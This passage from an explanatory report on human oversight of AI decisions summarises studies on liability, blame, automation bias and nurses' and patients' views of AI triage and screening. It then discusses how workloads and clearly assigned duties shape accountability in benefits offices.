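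Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer found a similar pressure to follow AI advice in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). They asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. Doctors who followed advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. Doctors who rejected advice to give unusual care, and gave the standard dose instead, gained no similar protection. A doctor who expects such judgments has little legal reason to reject AI advice.

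In both experiments, people read short descriptions and answered alone. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case with each other, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. The comparisons between versions are more reliable because the versions were assigned at random.

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) tested something closer to Elish's idea in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants judged imaginary crashes in which a person and a car's software shared control and a pedestrian died. If only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. If both made errors, they blamed the machine less. These results contradict a simple version of the crumple zone, in which people always blame the human. But a boundary that gives officials a duty to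 catch the machine's errors makes cases where both seem to have erred more common, because any harmful error that gets through looks like the official's mistake too.

### Nurses who are unsure who decides

For *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (2026), Mao, Liu and colleagues interviewed 18 triage nurses at two Shanghai hospitals in late 2025, ten of whom had used an AI triage system. Several nurses did not know how work would be divided between them and the AI, and one asked whether she or the AI should take the lead. Nurses who had used AI said that they could change its result when it conflicted with their own judgment, but that no clear rule set the limits of this power.

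They were also unsure about liability. One nurse asked who would be responsible if she followed the system exactly and a patient was treated too late. Mao and colleagues suggest that junior nurses may tend to follow the AI because they lack experience, while senior nurses may hesitate to change its result because no rule protects them. This is plausible, but the interviews did not measure how often either happens. Some participants may also have been cautious because head nurses helped recruit them.

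A clear rule may not remove the uncertainty. In nine other Shanghai emergency departments, nurses made the final triage decision under hospital protocol and could accept, question or override the AI. Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*, surveyed 162 nurses who had used the AI there for at least three months. They measured psychological safety, defined here as feeling able to use, question or override the AI, or report concerns about it, without fear of blame.

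Nurses who felt more psychologically safe had more favourable attitudes to the system. After the researchers accounted for how well the system suited the work and how explainable it was, a nurse one standard deviation higher on psychological safety was about 0.4 standard deviations more favourable (standardised coefficient 0.401, 95% interval 0.294 to 0.512). The survey cannot show which came first, and nurses may have felt safer because they liked the system. It also did not measure whether nurses who felt safe caught more of the AI's errors. It does suggest that nurses with the same formal authority can differ in how free they feel to use that authority.

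Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that such freedom depends on working relationships as well as on the person and the machine. A nurse may need a colleague to confirm a doubt, or a developer who will investigate it. Banks fears that confident AI output will make professionals less likely to ask each other for advice. The argument is theoretical, but it fits the child-welfare hotline, where workers limited the damage from wrong scores, apparently without discovering the fault. They might have found it by comparing a few odd scores with colleagues.

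van der Waa and colleagues looked at feelings of responsibility more directly. Seven health professionals sorted simulated patients in a pandemic with too few hospital beds. When a computer agent only gave advice, they rated their responsibility for the patients at 4.58 out of 5. When the agent decided some cases itself and left others to them, the average was 4.16. The sample is tiny, everyone tried the arrangements in the same order, and one person missed the arrangement that divided the cases, so the difference could easily be chance.

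Their comments are more informative than the scores. With advice only, the professionals felt responsible and in control, but many still changed their decision when the agent disagreed with them. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best". When the agent took some of the cases, its decisions used up intensive-care beds that the professionals wanted for their own patients, and most found it hard to keep an overview. A benefits office would face the same problem if software and officials both made awards from a fixed hardship fund. An official could be fully responsible for refusing a family when there was no money left to help them.

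In the last arrangement, the professionals set the agent's values beforehand and could then only watch as it decided every case. They were uncomfortable with this and did not feel responsible for the results. Some philosophers would still say the agent was under meaningful human control. It may be hard to persuade people to accept responsibility for an agent's decisions when they only set its values.

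### Women choosing a screening workflow

Patients also disagree about what it means for a person to be in charge. For *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?* (2025), Popic, Marinovich and colleagues held group discussions with 40 Australian women in 2022. After watching videos about AI and the evidence on its accuracy, the women compared four arrangements: AI working alone, AI as an aid to two radiologists, AI in place of one of the two radiologists, and triage in which AI alone cleared the lowest-risk mammograms.

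All the groups rejected using AI alone, partly because no person would be accountable, but the women disagreed about triage. Opponents thought human control meant that a person decides on every mammogram. Supporters thought people could stay in control by concentrating on the difficult mammograms and setting the threshold below which AI decides. In effect, opponents preferred to divide the work by stage, and supporters by case.

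Some women rejected the arrangement that kept both radiologists because they feared an AI aid would undermine the radiologists' independent judgment. They did not think involving two people was enough to guarantee accountability, and the experiments on automation bias support this concern.

The discussions took place before the MASAI trial reported its results. Better evidence might change some minds, but Popic and colleagues doubt that it would change all of them. Women who wanted a person to read every mammogram were not persuaded by the accuracy figures they saw, whereas women already open to triage tended to use those figures. The participants were younger and better educated than Australian women of screening age in general.

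People may want a human decider for reasons other than accuracy. In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) report on workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants thought AI could handle mechanical tasks but not morally complex judgments. They valued what the researchers call negotiability, the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. For example, a benefits claimant who missed a deadline because she was in hospital needs an official who can waive it. An official who may only confirm what the rules produce can't offer her that flexibility, even though a person signs the refusal.

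### A name on the decision and the power to prevent harm

Suppose software drafts 40 refusals an hour, and an official needs six minutes to check one properly. The official can check ten an hour and has to sign the other 30 unread or leave them in a queue. If a refusal signed unread is wrong, a court or newspaper can easily find out who signed it, but the manager who set the workload was in a better position to prevent the error. The official shares the responsibility if they could have left the files in the queue without being punished, but managers who discipline anyone who falls behind bear most of it.

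Who could have prevented a harm also depends on the kind of failure. An official who has time to read a file can fairly be held responsible for ignoring a payslip that contradicts the software. No official can see from one file that a model selects too many foreign applicants, as happened in the Netherlands, so someone with access to the overall figures has to answer for that. A fault in the software's calculations may be visible only to the provider. Before using the software, a benefits office could assign each of these duties to a named person and check that each person has the necessary records and staff. Logs would then help show who failed in which duty, whereas a log of signatures would mostly identify the official.

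Nobody can fairly be blamed for not foreseeing a truly unknown failure mode, but people can be responsible for looking for such failures and responding to the first signs of one. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be built so that an overseer can stop them. In a benefits office, an official who finds the third mixed-up wage record of the week can refuse to act on those three files. But stopping the software for every claimant may need a senior manager's approval, and until that manager acts, other officials will keep receiving files with the same fault.
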